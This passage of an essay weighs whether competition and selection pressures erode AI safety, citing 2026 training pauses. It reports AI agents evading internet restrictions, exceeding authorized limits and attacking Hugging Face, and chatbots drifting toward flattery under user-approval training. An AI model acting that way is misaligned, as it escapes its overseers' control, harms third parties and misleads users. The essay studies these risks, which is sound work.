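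Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must erode safety. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it, and accidents damaged an airline's reputation. They concede that AI has more uses than aircraft, can fail in more ways, and is harder for its engineers to understand. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

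The Marginal Revolution blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) asks why Hendrycks offers no formal model, given how many exist in evolutionary biology and economics. Such a model would have to explain why rule-breaking agents leave more copies even when customers, courts and developers try to stop them.

A closed loop that trains on users' approval falls between deliberate breeding and blind selection. Boudry and Friederich cite Darwin's idea of unconscious selection, in which people changed a breed just by favoring the animals they liked. Users similarly change a chatbot by favoring the replies they like, while the developer controls the copying. The comparison with airlines is also weaker here because passengers hear about crashes, but users often cannot tell that a reply was false or flattering. Market pressure may therefore not correct such replies.

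A 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly contrasts "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want human control of AI reproduction to be centralized and "absolute and complete". In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest.

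Cursor acts as Composer's breeder, because it sets the reward and can stop the releases. But if software approves each version, Cursor does not have full control between interventions.

### What the 2026 pauses show

In 2026 two leading AI companies paused some of their training, which they should have found very hard to do if competition had taken control away from developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training the company's latest models for deployment, and a hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

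OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The pause covered other training of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

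These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop even when its rivals are close. They also fit the pattern of acting late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not discover its agents' likely role until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Competition still affects what companies will promise. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It paused some training that summer anyway, but pausing part of a training program sets a company back less than pausing all of it. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies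 to coordinate their pace. Coordination would hardly be necessary if a company could slow down alone without falling far behind.

The pauses are weaker evidence about loops that learn from users, because they followed break-ins and escapes by agents, which are hard to ignore once somebody finds them. A chatbot that flatters its users slightly more each week causes no such incident, and its ratings and revenue may rise. Its developer could stop the loop at any time, but would have a reason to do so only if the developer tracked something that pleasing users does not improve, such as how often the chatbot corrects a false claim.
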